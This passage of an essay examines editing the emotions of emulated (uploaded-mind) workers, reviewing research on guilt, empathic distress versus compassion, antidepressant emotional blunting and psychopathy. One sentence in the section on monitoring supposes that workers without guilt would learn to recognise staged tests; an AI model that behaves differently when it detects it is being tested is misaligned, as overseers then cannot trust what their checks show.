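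Guilt also makes people easy to manipulate. The trustee in the table paid whatever the investor seemed to expect. An employer could exploit this by telling a worker with a strong conscience that customers were counting on the worker to skip its rest.

Anger is the best-known drawback of shame. Miceli and Castelfranchi point to findings that anger is associated with the urge to withdraw but not with the low opinion of oneself, so shame and anger may be less closely linked than psychologists have thought. Guilt-prone people, by contrast, get angry about as often as others but are more likely to talk the problem through, according to *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*.

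### Watching, reputation and rules

An employer who removed guilt and shame would have to get decent behaviour some other way, most obviously by monitoring. Monitoring would work better on emulations than on people, because an employer could record everything an emulated worker did, or test copies of the worker in staged situations where they could steal.

Penalties are harder to make large enough when checks are rare. The trustee who keeps everything gains 20 units, so if an auditor looks at one case in a hundred, the penalty has to exceed 2,000 units to make cheating unprofitable on average. Workers paid barely more than the cost of their hardware don't have that much to lose, and the threat of deletion won't deter a copy that is due to end that night anyway. Staged tests show only how workers behave in situations the tester thought of, and workers without guilt would have a strong reason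 to learn to recognize the tests.

Monitoring also enforces the wishes of whoever controls it. The accountant's employer is the one cheating the pensioners, so perfect surveillance at the firm would catch the accountant trying to report the cheating.

Reputation doesn't have this flaw, because customers and other firms can punish an employer as well as a worker. But it only works against misconduct that people discover, and blame is hard to assign among copies. If one of a thousand identical clerks cheats a customer who can't tell which, each clerk bears a thousandth of the suspicion, and the guilty one may be gone by evening. The damage to their shared name would give all the copies some reason to watch each other, especially long-lived copies who expected to need the name again.

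Explicit rules can guide a worker who has no audience and no reputation to protect, but only if the worker wants to follow them. The vmPFC patients knew what they owed but paid back less. People can also comply with a rule through ignorance. An accountant who never opens the pension ledger never breaks a rule against concealing fraud. The firm could require accountants to open every ledger, but whoever wrote that rule would have to know in advance where the harm might be.

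Guilt is also a poor defence against willful ignorance, as the experiments on avoiding information show. A worker without guilt would have less reason to avoid information, and might make a useful inspector if it passed everything it found to someone with a conscience. But if it could also suppress findings, anyone could bribe it to do so.

None of these substitutes works well when the worker is alone, the harm is unexpected and the employer would prefer not to hear about it. Guilt sometimes does, as it did for the anonymous students who left $4 on the table. An editor should therefore leave alone the guilt people feel before they act, when they can still change their minds. Shortening the guilt that lingers after a worker has owned up and made amends would be much safer.

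Misplaced guilt may not need an edit. If guilt rests on a belief that one is responsible, as Miceli and Castelfranchi argue, showing the surviving worker how the employer chose which copy to delete might relieve it. If that failed, the worker could ask for the feeling to be weakened. The employer should not decide whether a worker's guilt is misplaced, because the firm that underpaid its pensioners would also call the accountant's guilt misplaced.

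## Empathic distress and compassion

Guilt gets people to repair harm they have done. But most of the suffering people come across is not their fault, and helping with it takes some concern for the sufferer. If that concern doesn't have to be painful, an editor could spare an emulated worker a lot of pain without making it much less moral.

Suppose an emulated worker answers calls on a helpline, and a caller says that her son has died. Empathy is sharing some of her sadness while knowing that it is hers. Empathic distress is suffering almost as if the son were the worker's own, and wanting the call to end. Compassion is warm concern for her and a wish to help. Klimecki and Singer (2017), in *The Compassionate Brain*, treat distress and compassion as two different responses that can develop from empathy. A worker that took such calls for what it experienced as years might break down from distress,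 so its employer would have both humane and commercial reasons to remove the distress.

### Helping when it is easy to leave

In the early 1980s the American psychologist Daniel Batson devised a way to tell distress from concern for a victim. Distressed people want their own discomfort to stop, and they can achieve that by walking away as well as by helping. Walking away doesn't satisfy people who are concerned for the victim, because the victim is still suffering.

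In Batson's 1981 experiment, 44 women watched what they took to be a live broadcast of a student called Elaine receiving electric shocks. Elaine reacted badly, which she explained by saying that she had fallen from a horse onto an electric fence as a child. The experimenter asked each viewer whether she would take the remaining shocks in Elaine's place. Half of the women knew they could leave if they refused, while the others knew they would have to keep watching. To vary how much the women cared about Elaine, Batson had shown each of them a questionnaire that made Elaine's values and interests look either very similar to the viewer's or very different. The table shows the share who agreed to take the shocks.

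| | Could leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed similar | 91% | 82% |
| Elaine seemed different | 18% | 64% |

Most women who felt close to Elaine took her place even when they could have left. Each group had only 11 women, but a second experiment had a similar result. Participants took a sugar pill and were told it would cause either concern or distress, so that they would attribute the other feeling to Elaine's situation. When leaving was easy, 83% of those who noticed mainly concern helped, compared with 33% of those who noticed mainly distress.

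Concern does not always lead people to help. In a 1983 study, Batson's group made the shocks a helper would take sound much worse, and even people who had reported mostly concern tended to leave if they could. Robert Cialdini and colleagues later argued that people who feel close to a victim partly see themselves in the victim, so their help is less selfless than it looks. That matters a lot for whether altruism exists, but less for the victim, who gets help either way.

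Among the women who felt little for Elaine, only 2 of 11 helped when they could leave, but 7 of 11 helped when they had to keep watching. Distress probably explains much of that difference, though guilt at sitting there may have contributed. A mind without distress would therefore lose one of the few things that might move it to help someone it didn't care about.

### Teaching the two feelings

Batson relied on Elaine's story to evoke feelings in his participants, whereas the neuroscientists Olga Klimecki and Tania Singer and their colleagues tried to teach the feelings. For *Functional Neural Plasticity and Associated Changes in Positive Affect After Compassion Training*, Klimecki, Leiberg and colleagues taught compassion to 28 women and a memory technique to 30 others. Each course began with a six-hour day, followed by evening classes and practice at home. In the compassion course, the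 women pictured someone they loved, such as a child, and concentrated on the warmth they felt. They then tried to extend that warmth to themselves, to a neutral person, to someone in difficulty and finally to strangers.

Before and after the course, the women lay in a brain scanner and watched 24 silent film clips, each 10 to 18 seconds long. Half came from news and documentary footage of people in distress, such as a woman crying after an earthquake. The rest showed people doing everyday things. After each clip, the women rated their empathy, positive feelings and negative feelings from 0 to 10.

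After training in compassion, women reported more positive feelings, even while watching people suffer. Their negative feelings didn't fall, although the researchers had expected them to, but the link between empathy and negative feelings weakened. Before the course, the women who reported more empathy also reported more negative feelings (a correlation of 0.69), but afterwards the correlation was only 0.15.

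A second experiment, *Differential pattern of functional brain plasticity after compassion and empathy training* (2013), taught the same people empathy and then compassion. According to *A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes*, 25 women took both courses while 28 others learned memory techniques. For about a week, the first group imagined other people's suffering as their own, using phrases such as "I share your pain". They then felt worse during the clips, including those of ordinary life. After a further week of compassion training, their negative feelings had returned to the starting level and their positive feelings had risen.

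In the brain scans, empathy training increased activity in the anterior insula and the anterior midcingulate cortex, which also respond when people are in pain themselves. Compassion training increased activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, the subgenual cingulate and the ventral striatum, which researchers associate with reward and affection. The first two lie within or next to the inner part of the vmPFC, where damage made Lockwood's patients less willing to help a stranger, so an editor who wanted to keep compassion would have to be very careful there.

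These results suggest that the two feelings are separable, but the second experiment had no group that stopped training after learning empathy. Some of the recovery in the second week may have been the effects of the empathy exercises wearing off. The women gained warmth, but their distress did not fall below its starting level in either experiment.

Long practice doesn't seem to remove the response to suffering either. Lutz, Brefczynski-Lewis and colleagues (2008), in *Regulation of the Neural Circuitry of Emotion by Compassion Meditation*, played sounds of people in distress to novice and expert meditators. The experts, who had practiced for thousands of hours, responded more strongly in the middle insula. Klimecki and Singer also describe an experiment in which experienced Buddhist meditators watched the distressing clips. Reinterpreting a scene to make it less upsetting did most to reduce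 their negative feelings, while compassion did most to increase their positive ones.

### From feeling to helping

Leiberg, Klimecki and Singer (2011), in *Short-Term Compassion Training Increases Prosocial Behavior in a Newly Developed Prosocial Game*, tested whether women trained in compassion would give something up to help a stranger. Each woman steered a character through a maze towards a treasure worth half a Swiss franc. Coloured gates fell across the paths, and players needed a matching key to open each one. Another player, supposedly at a research institute elsewhere in Europe, sometimes ran out of keys, and the woman could use one of her own to let that player through. In some rounds there was a 25% chance that she would then need the key herself.

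The 27 women trained in compassion helped more than before when they played again two to five days after the training, but the 32 who trained their memory did not. The increase was barely significant (p = 0.04), and only on a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility of a fall. An ordinary two-sided test would give about 0.08. The compassion group also shared no more money than before in a dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum to give away. Leiberg and colleagues think people share in that game out of fairness rather than kindness, so compassion training might not affect it.

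The ReSource Project, a much larger study that Singer led, supports that distinction. It ran for nine months with 332 people and measured helping and generosity in thirteen ways, according to *Distinct mental trainings differentially affect altruistically motivated, norm motivated, and self-reported prosocial behaviour*. Participants took three-month courses in attention, in care and compassion, and in understanding other people's perspectives. *Differential benefits of mental training types* explains that the main groups began with attention and took the other two courses in different orders so that researchers could compare the effects. The compassion exercises increased altruistic behaviour but not behaviour that follows social norms, according to the summary in *The impact of mindfulness meditation on social and moral behavior*.

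This suggests that compassion can't replace guilt. A very compassionate emulated clerk might comfort a customer in tears and still keep money it owed to another customer who never called.

### How much the training proves

The participants in the early experiments were young women recruited through advertisements for mental training. They rated their own feelings, and in the first film experiment the researchers encouraged them to use their training while watching. After a day of practising warmth, a woman could easily guess which ratings the researchers hoped for. In the helping study, the researchers assigned people to courses by which dates suited them, not at random. That study and the first film experiment also seem to have drawn largely on the same women, so they don't count as independent evidence.

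Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues (2021) tested the role of expectations more directly in *Effects of compassion training on brain responses to suffering others*. They randomly assigned 57 people to four weeks of compassion exercises on a phone, to repeated exposure to stories of suffering, or to a placebo that they described as the compassion-enhancing hormone oxytocin. The medial orbitofrontal response rose more after the exercises than after exposure alone. The exercises' advantage over the placebo appeared only at a looser statistical threshold, so expecting to feel compassion may account for some of the effect.

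Ute Kreplin, Miguel Farias and Inti Brazil found in their meta-analysis *The limited prosocial effects of meditation* (2018) that meditation raised compassion only in studies whose meditation teacher was also an author, and only in comparisons with people on a waiting list. Meditators showed no reliable gain over people who took some other course.

Later trials have found small effects. *Boosting Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice* reports an experiment with app-based exercises in which compassion for others rose by 0.24 to 0.35 standard deviations, but a mindfulness course helped as much as exercises about feelings did. *Longitudinal effects of compassion training on emotion regulation and prosocial moral development* (Sun, 2026) compared eight weeks of compassion training with relaxation classes among 876 pupils in China. A year later, the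 compassion group had gained about 0.28 standard deviations more on a measure of prosocial moral development. Short courses probably make people slightly kinder, but the effect is too small to make up for a serious loss of concern.

### Bloom's case against empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom draws on Singer's research in *Against Empathy* (2016). Bloom objects to feeling what other people feel, not to caring about or understanding them. He compares empathy to a spotlight, which picks out one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. It favours people who are attractive, nearby or similar to us, and it doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people suffering, since nobody can feel the pain of a thousand people a thousand times as strongly. It also wears people out. He prefers compassion guided by reasoning.

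One of Bloom's examples is an experiment that Batson and colleagues published in 1995. Participants heard an interview with Sheri, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness, and could move her up a waiting list for treatment, ahead of children who were sicker or had waited longer. A third of those told to stay objective moved her up, compared with nearly three-quarters of those told to imagine how she felt.

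But what Batson calls empathy is concern for the other person, which is close to what Singer calls compassion, so the experiment is at least as good an argument against compassion. A worker who felt no distress could still push Sheri ahead of the others out of tenderness, so removing distress would not make the decision fair.

Other critics reply that empathy's limits are partly chosen. Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne (2011) showed people either one or eight child refugees from Darfur. People felt less compassion for the eight than for the one only if they expected to be asked for money. They may have suppressed their compassion because they expected it to cost them money. If so, empathy has fewer built-in limits than Bloom thinks, but people have a motive to avoid it. An employer who paid for a worker's time would also have a motive to avoid empathy in the worker.

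Bloom's argument still helps in deciding how much distress a worker needs. It gives good reasons not to let distress set priorities, but much less support for the claim that people would notice suffering, or bother about it, if it had never troubled them.

### What painkillers do to concern

Drugs offer a more direct test, because they can reduce a feeling without teaching anyone to replace it. Dominik Mischkowski, Jennifer Crocker and Baldwin Way gave people a single dose of paracetamol or a placebo. Those who took paracetamol showed less empathy when they read about other people's physical and emotional pain, and when they imagined someone else hearing painful blasts of noise. *Acetaminophen study yields new insights into neurobiological underpinnings of empathy* (Tully and Petrinovic, 2016) connects the result to the theory that people use some of the same brain processes to feel an emotion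 and to share someone else's.

Paracetamol seems to dull feelings in general, so it is a poor model of removing distress alone. Mischkowski, Crocker and Way (2019), in *A Social Analgesic?*, found that 1,000 milligrams also reduced participants' pleasure at other people's good fortune and their warm feelings towards those people, though participants still recognised the events as good. Antidepressants may have a similar effect.

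In several experiments, people who took a sugar pill they believed was a strong painkiller felt less pain themselves and reported less empathy for others' pain. *A pill as a quick solution* (Banwinkler, Rütgen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the opioid blocker naltrexone reversed both effects. This suggests that the body's own pain-relief system affects both people's own pain and their empathy for the pain of others.

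However, Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021) found in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain* that relieving pain in one part of the body did not specifically lower empathy for pain there. Banwinkler and colleagues surveyed 940 people and found no link between how often they took painkillers and their empathy or helpfulness. People who were quicker to take painkillers reported slightly less concern for others (a correlation of −0.12), but the drugs are an unlikely cause because actual use showed no such link.

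The most relevant experiment measured helping as well as feeling. Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues (2022), in *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person’s Pain*, gave 45 people a fake painkiller and compared them with 45 who got nothing. On each of 75 trials, a partner was due to receive six painful shocks, and participants could squeeze a handle to prevent between one and five of them. (The partner worked for the researchers and received no shocks.)

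The fake painkiller made participants' own pain feel milder, but it didn't reliably lower their ratings of the partner's pain or of how unpleasant it was to watch. The preregistered study thus failed to replicate the earlier result. The fake painkiller did reduce helping slightly. Participants who took it were less willing to work when they could prevent only one shock, and once they had agreed to help, they squeezed slightly less hard. When they could prevent more shocks, they were as willing as other participants.

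Across both groups, people who found the partner's pain more unpleasant to watch also helped more often (a correlation of 0.22). How severe they judged the pain to be was almost unrelated to how often they helped (0.01). The first correlation is weak, and the researchers did not plan the analysis in advance. But it suggests that feeling bad about someone's pain adds some motivation to help beyond knowing about the pain, at least when helping achieves little.

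### Compassion without distress

The evidence is fairly hopeful for an adult mind that loses its distress but keeps everything else. Warmth can grow while distress stays the same, and in Batson's experiments concern was enough to make people help when they could have left. People with one-sided amygdala damage also stayed willing to think about refugee children's feelings, though doing so seemed to bother them less. An emulated helpline worker would probably still want to comfort the bereaved mother.

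A worker without distress would be more likely to fail people it already felt nothing for. It could listen indefinitely to a caller it found tiresome and feel no pressure to act. It might also offer fewer small acts of help, as people did in the painkiller experiment, and the missed acts would add up across thousands of calls a day. A safer edit would limit how strong distress could get and how long it lasted after a call, so that a caller's suffering still troubled the worker briefly.

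An employer could test the edited copy with the choice from Batson's experiments. The copy would hear from a caller in trouble, sometimes one it had reason to dislike, and could either make a sacrifice to help or easily hang up. If it helped much less than the unedited copy did, the edit had removed more than discomfort.

There is much less evidence about minds that have never felt distress. The compassion courses asked people to begin with the warmth they already felt for someone they loved, and the helping study excluded anyone with marked alexithymia. The closest parallel may be people born unable to feel physical pain. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues (2006) tested twelve of them and found that they could recognize pain in other people's faces about as well as healthy people could. But when they watched videos of injuries without seeing the victim's face or hearing a cry, they rated the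 pain lower than healthy people did, and their ratings depended heavily on how empathetic they were in general. They had presumably all felt fear and sadness, so they could base their concern for pain on other kinds of suffering, whereas a mind with no unpleasant feelings would have nothing comparable to draw on.

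## Emotional blunting from antidepressants

Very few people are born without unpleasant feelings, but millions take antidepressants, which can mute those feelings, often along with pleasant ones. More than nine million people in England received antidepressants in 2025/26, according to Watson's *Nine million people prescribed antidepressants in England* (2026). The most familiar type is the selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor (SSRI), which blocks neurons from reabsorbing the serotonin they release to signal to one another.

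Antidepressants are the closest thing in wide use to a graded, reversible edit of the emotions, because doctors can raise or lower the dose or stop the drug. Many people get withdrawal symptoms when they stop, a problem that editing emotions in software might avoid.

### What patients describe

Emotional blunting is a general weakening of both pleasant and unpleasant feelings. Patients may be unable to cry at bad news, or may know they ought to feel sad without feeling it. They may look forward to things less, enjoy music less and feel less love for their partners and children. Anger, worry and guilt can weaken too. In one set of interviews, nearly all the patients who described the effect had stopped caring about things that used to matter to them. Some neglected their work or got into money trouble, and many became less sensitive to other people's feelings. Others quarrelled less with their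 families and thought more clearly about their problems. The interviewers had recruited only people who complained of emotional side effects, so the interviews can't show how common these changes are.

Survey estimates of emotional blunting vary. In *Adverse emotional and interpersonal effects reported by 1829 New Zealanders* (2014), 60% of people recently prescribed antidepressants reported feeling emotionally numb, 42% had fewer positive feelings and 39% cared less about others. De las Cuevas (2026), in *Emotional Blunting During Antidepressant Treatment*, mentions a later international survey with a blunting rate of 71%, but warns that people with complaints may be more likely to take part.

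In *Emotional blunting with antidepressant treatments*, Goodwin, Price and colleagues reduced this problem by inviting members of existing survey panels in Britain, Canada and the United States. Of 669 people each taking one antidepressant, 46% reported blunting. It seemed rarer with bupropion, which doesn't act on serotonin, but only 40 people were taking it. Two of the researchers worked for the drug maker Servier.

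### The drug or the depression

Depression itself can flatten people's feelings, so the 46% who reported blunting must include some people whose blunting the drug didn't cause. The more depressed Goodwin's blunted patients were, the higher they scored on a blunting questionnaire (a correlation of 0.52). Those with few symptoms of depression averaged 35 points, compared with 26 for people who had recovered and stopped taking antidepressants. That difference suggests an effect of the drug, but some gap would exist even without one, because only patients who had already reported blunting filled in the questionnaire, whereas the recovered group wasn't selected that way.

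Patients also find it hard to tell the causes apart. Christensen, Ren and Fagiolini (2022), in *Emotional blunting in patients with depression. Part I*, surveyed 752 people with blunting in Brazil, Canada and Spain. Of these, 56% blamed their depression, 27% blamed both the depression and the drug, and fewer than 10% blamed the drug alone. Yet 45% agreed that their antidepressant kept them from feeling their emotions in some way. Two of the three authors worked for Lundbeck, another drug maker.

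De las Cuevas suggests some clues that help doctors tell blunting from depression that has outlasted treatment. Blunting often begins after a patient starts the drug or raises the dose, weakens bad feelings as well as good ones, and may improve at a lower dose. With lingering depression, the low mood usually remains. A doctor who mistakes blunting for depression may raise the dose when it should be lowered. Someone adjusting the mood of a listless emulated worker could easily make the same mistake.

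Of Goodwin's 310 patients with emotional blunting, 38% viewed it positively, 37% viewed it negatively and the rest were neutral. Those with stronger blunting tended to dislike it more. De las Cuevas adds that the same person may welcome blunting during a crisis and find it a burden a year later. An emulated worker's consent during a crisis would therefore be a poor guide to what it would want afterwards. A worker who had stopped caring about most things might also not ask for its feelings back.

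### How strongly rewards steer a choice

Trials in healthy volunteers separate the effects of antidepressants from those of depression. *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity* (Langley, Armand and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of 66 people in Copenhagen. They took either a placebo or 20 milligrams of escitalopram, a common SSRI, every day for at least 21 days, and 26 on average, before the main tests.

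In one test, volunteers repeatedly chose between two patterns on a screen. The better pattern earned the word "correct" on most trials but not all, and the odds later swapped. The two groups made similar numbers of mistakes, so Langley and colleagues fitted a model to the sequence of choices. It assumes that players build up a learned value Q for each pattern and then choose by this rule:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ρ(QA − QB)))

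P(A) is the probability of choosing pattern A, and ρ (rho) is reinforcement sensitivity, or how strongly learned rewards and punishments steer the next choice. The rule has the same form as the one for Lockwood's squeezing task. At a ρ of zero, a player ignores what the patterns are worth and chooses at random. The table shows how often a player picks the better option at two invented levels of sensitivity:

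| Difference in learned value | ρ = 4 | ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 73% |
| 1.0 | 98% | 88% |

Over a hundred choices with a difference of 0.5, the less sensitive player picks the worse option about 27 times instead of 12. This player has learned just as much about the options but uses that knowledge less.

Volunteers on escitalopram had lower reinforcement sensitivity than those on placebo. The estimated difference was about 2.8, but the 90% credible interval ran from 0.4 to 5.3, so the true difference could be anything from trivial to large.

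A second test gave a similar result. Each opening choice usually led to one of two places where players could win, and occasionally to the other. Volunteers on escitalopram were less likely to repeat an opening choice after a win. In the raw figures, this difference appeared mainly when players had won by the unusual route. After those wins, 81% of the escitalopram group repeated their choice, compared with 88% of the placebo group. Switching is not clearly a mistake in that case, because the other opening choice leads more reliably back to the place where they had won. Both groups were equally good at this kind of planning.

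Langley and colleagues found that escitalopram had no reliable effect on memory, attention, self-control, gambling or recognising emotions. On the questionnaires, the only reliable difference was that people taking it had more trouble reaching orgasm.

### Learning less from losses

Langley, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram*, reported another game that 64 volunteers from the same trial had played in a brain scanner. Some pairs of pictures offered a chance to win money and others a risk of losing it. The game measured the learning rate α, which sets how far each result moves a learned value:

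new value = old value + α × (result − old value)

Suppose a picture starts with a value of 0 and a loss counts as −1. After three losses in a row, a player with an α of 0.30 values the picture at −0.66, and a player with an α of 0.15 values it at −0.39.

These rates are invented, but Langley and colleagues found the same gap of 0.15 in learning from punishment. People on escitalopram learned more slowly from losses than people on placebo, while their learning from wins didn't reliably differ. The evidence is weak because the 90% interval for the gap ran from 0.01 to 0.31, and the two groups chose the better picture about equally often.

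The scanner game also showed no difference in reinforcement sensitivity, which weakens the earlier result, since nearly all the same people took part in both. Sensitivity may depend on the task, or one of the findings may be due to chance.

The two kinds of change would cause different mistakes. With a low learning rate for punishment, the emulated surgeon whose familiar technique is slowly failing would need more bad operations before thinking worse of the technique. With low reinforcement sensitivity, the surgeon would realise that another technique was now better but still use the old one too often.

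Low sensitivity can occasionally help. Luo, Kanen and colleagues (2023), in *Comparable roles for serotonin in rats and humans*, note that researchers sometimes call it "random exploration", because people who don't always pick the option that seems best try the others more often. The surgeon might discover a better technique by accident, but patients would bear the risk of the experiments.

### One dose and several weeks

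A single dose of an SSRI can make people react more to negative feedback. In *Dissociable effects of acute SSRI (escitalopram) on executive, learning and emotional functions* (Skandali, Rowe and colleagues, 2018), 65 healthy people took either 20 milligrams of escitalopram or a placebo and started the tests three hours later. In the pattern game, the escitalopram group made an average of 4.6 errors before learning which pattern was better, compared with 1.8 for the placebo group. When misleading feedback marked the better pattern as wrong, the escitalopram group abandoned it about 15% of the time, compared with 5% for the placebo group. They were also worse at shifting attention to a new feature of the patterns, but faster at stopping an action they had already begun. Their responses to emotional words and faces didn't change.

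Luo and colleagues fitted the learning model to the same choices and found that the dose had slowed learning from reward but hadn't increased learning from punishment. There was also weak evidence that it had lowered reinforcement sensitivity. So the volunteers may have given up the better pattern too easily because they had never come to value it much, rather than because punishment affected them more.

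Scientists think a first dose might differ from long use because the neurons that produce serotonin have receptors that detect it and slow their firing. A first dose raises serotonin around these neurons, so they fire less and may release less of it elsewhere in the brain. According to Langley's 2023 paper, a meta-analysis found that serotonin levels drop in the first week of treatment and rise over the next two.

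Langley and colleagues also describe two studies of intermediate length, by Michely and colleagues and by Scholl and colleagues. Together with the results above, they make an untidy picture:

| Time on an SSRI | Learning from reward | Learning from punishment |
|---|---|---|
| One dose (Luo and colleagues) | weaker | no clear change |
| One week (Michely and colleagues) | weaker | stronger |
| Two weeks (Scholl and colleagues) | stronger | stronger |
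| About 26 days (Langley and colleagues, scanner game) | no clear change | weaker |

These were different games, with different rewards and doses, so the table doesn't trace one process over time, and nobody could use it to predict the effects of a year on the drug. It does suggest that an employer who tested a similar edit to an emulated worker on the first afternoon might learn very little about how the worker would behave a month later.

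### Paying to spare others pain

The best-known experiments on serotonin and morality also used single doses. In 2010 Molly Crockett and colleagues gave healthy people 30 milligrams of citalopram, the older drug from which chemists derived escitalopram. It made them more likely than a placebo did to say that killing one person to save several was forbidden, but only when the harm was direct and upsetting, such as pushing a man in front of a train. They also rejected fewer unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game. Patients with vmPFC damage are less likely than healthy people to call such killings forbidden, and they reject more unfair offers.

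Crockett and colleagues think that citalopram increased harm aversion, or reluctance to hurt others. This would also explain the Ultimatum Game results, because rejecting an offer takes money away from the person who made it. People who scored high on an empathy questionnaire showed stronger effects. In an earlier experiment by Crockett's group, volunteers whose serotonin was lowered through diet rejected more unfair offers. Citalopram had the opposite effect, which suggests that it did strengthen serotonin's effects here, even though a single dose may reduce serotonin release in some brain regions.

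In a 2015 study by Crockett's group, volunteers chose between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer shocks. The shocks were painful and were sometimes for the volunteer and sometimes for a stranger, but the volunteer always got the money. On average, volunteers on a placebo gave up about 35 pence per shock to spare themselves and 44 pence to spare the stranger. Those on the antidepressant citalopram gave up about 60 pence to spare themselves and 73 pence to spare the stranger.

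The drug raised both prices by about two-thirds, so it probably made people care more about pain of any kind without making them less selfish. Being more averse to harm isn't always a moral improvement. The accountant has to get a manager into trouble to help the underpaid pensioners, and an accountant who hated hurting anyone might say nothing.

This effect may not last. After 26 days on escitalopram, Langley's volunteers did not differ reliably from the placebo group on a moral judgment task or in the Ultimatum Game. But Langley's tests did not include Crockett's moral task or involve hurting a real person, so long use could still change how much people would pay to spare a stranger pain.

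### Watching someone suffer

Markus Rütgen and colleagues (2019) found what may be the opposite effect after longer treatment. They showed films of people in pain to 29 patients with depression, before and after three months on antidepressants, and to 35 healthy people. Before treatment, the patients responded much as the healthy group did. Afterwards, the films upset them less, and brain regions that usually respond to others' pain were less active.

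The patients judged the pain of the people in the films as well as before, and found electric shocks to themselves just as unpleasant, so their feelings had not simply gone numb. Painkillers, by contrast, seem in at least some studies to dull both people's own pain and their empathy.

Rütgen's group concluded that the treatment caused the change. Depression is an unlikely cause, since patients and healthy people did not differ before treatment. But no patients took a placebo, and those whose depression improved most also showed the largest drop in empathy, so recovery could have made them less easily upset with or without the drug. Seeing similar films a second time may also have contributed, though healthy people saw them twice too.

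It isn't clear that these patients would help others less. Less distress might make it easier to stay with someone in pain, though the fake painkiller experiment hinted that distress makes people slightly more willing to help. Rütgen's patients had no chance to help, so their results don't show whether treatment made them less willing to. A better test would give depressed patients an antidepressant or a placebo and have them choose between more money for themselves and fewer shocks for a stranger, as Crockett's volunteers did. They would make these choices after one dose and again after three months.

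### What a dampened worker would be like

There is very little evidence of how antidepressants change conduct outside the laboratory. Yasmina Molero and colleagues (2015) compared convictions for violent crime among about 850,000 Swedes while they were taking SSRIs and while they were not. People aged 15 to 24 were convicted more often during treatment, with a hazard ratio of 1.43, but older people showed no clear difference. People often start treatment when their lives are going badly, which could explain the result for the young. Convictions also don't measure everyday moral conduct, such as visiting a sick friend or owning up to a mistake at work.

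On the evidence so far, a moderate general dampening of emotion would probably leave an emulated worker competent at tasks with clear answers. It might make the worker slightly worse at noticing that something had stopped working, or at acting on it, and an error count would detect these failures last. The effect on the worker's concern for others is harder to predict. Many patients report caring less, but nobody has shown that the drug alone is responsible, and experiments on moral choice have produced conflicting results depending on how long people took the drug and what the researchers measured.

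This uncertainty is a reason not to dampen a whole workforce. The uncertainty matters less for a worker in despair, whose judgment and concern for others may already be suffering. Such a worker could choose the edit for a fixed period, at the lowest strength that helps. Because an emulation's edit could be switched off cleanly, the worker could regain its full feelings at regular intervals and decide whether to continue while it still cared about the answer.

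## Psychopathy and alexithymia

People whose feelings fade on an antidepressant can usually remember having them, but most people with psychopathy or alexithymia have never been any other way. People with psychopathy have little concern for others, usually from childhood, while people with alexithymia may have feelings but struggle to tell what they are. Comparing the two conditions helps to show whether it would be worst for an edited worker to lose its feelings, its ability to notice them, or its concern for other people.

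### Cold but not emotionless

The American psychiatric manual doesn't list psychopathy as a separate diagnosis. Clinicians usually assess it in offenders with the revised Psychopathy Checklist, scoring 20 traits from 0 to 2 after a long interview and a search of the person's records. Some of the traits are emotional or interpersonal, such as shallow feeling, lack of remorse and superficial charm. Others concern behaviour, such as impulsiveness, irresponsibility and trouble at an early age. Two people can therefore have the same total score but quite different traits. Outside prison, researchers mostly use self-report questionnaires.

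Marsh (2013) estimates in *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* that extreme psychopathy affects 1–2% of people and as many as half of violent offenders. Psychopathic traits vary by degree, so a "psychopath" in a study is someone who scored above the researchers' cutoff.

Marsh argues that fear is the emotion psychopaths most clearly lack. They sweat less than other people while waiting for something unpleasant, and they are worse at recognising fear in faces and voices. They seem to get at least as angry as other people, and they are just as excited by the prospect of a reward. Robert Hare, the psychologist who developed the checklist, interviewed a bank robber who had seen a frightened teller vomit on the money and didn't understand why she had done so. When Hare asked whether his own heart ever pounded, the man said of course it did, during sex and fights.

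Callousness can appear early in childhood, and Marsh cites estimates that genes account for 43% to 71% of the differences in callousness between people. Bad parenting goes with worse behaviour in most children, but the quality of parenting makes little difference to callous children, who don't seem to learn something that other children learn from their upbringing.

### Learning that it is wrong to hit

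Many social animals stop attacking when their opponent shows signs of submission. The neuroscientist James Blair proposed that people have a similar mechanism, which makes them stop when they see someone in distress, and that psychopaths may lack it.

The mechanism would also teach children to avoid causing harm. *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy* describes this as ordinary learning from punishment. For example, when a girl hits her brother and he cries, she finds the crying unpleasant, and after a few such episodes even the thought of hitting him is unpleasant. If his crying doesn't bother her, the only punishment is a scolding from her parents, so she learns that hitting is one more thing that adults forbid.

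Blair's test of this idea depends on the distinction between moral and conventional wrongs. Hitting someone is a moral wrong because it harms the victim, while wearing the wrong clothes to school only breaks a convention. According to Blair, healthy children can tell the two apart from the age of 39 months. Researchers usually test this by asking whether an act would be all right if the teacher allowed it. Young children say yes about talking in class and no about pulling hair.

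Blair gave adult inmates a version of this test, and the psychopaths failed to make the distinction, as he had predicted. But his theory implies that a psychopath should see hitting as a mere breach of the rules, which an authority could permit. The psychopaths instead said that nearly everything, including breaches of convention, was wrong whatever the authorities said.

Blair's explanation was that inmates who hoped for release wanted to show how seriously they took rules. The philosopher Neil Levy (2013) points out in *Psychopaths and blame* that the answers might equally mean that psychopaths see all rules as moral. In *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders*, Dolan and Fullam mention that Blair's psychopaths rarely referred to the victim's welfare when they explained why an act was wrong. This helps Blair's case, because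 an inmate trying to look reformed had good reason to mention the victim, so the omission is hard to explain as pretence.

### A stricter test

In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni and colleagues gave 109 prisoners a list of misdeeds and asked them to pick out those that would be wrong even if no rule forbade them. They told the prisoners that exactly half qualified, which removed the incentive to condemn everything. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did. Intelligence accounted for 54% of the variation in their answers, according to Levy. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there isn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

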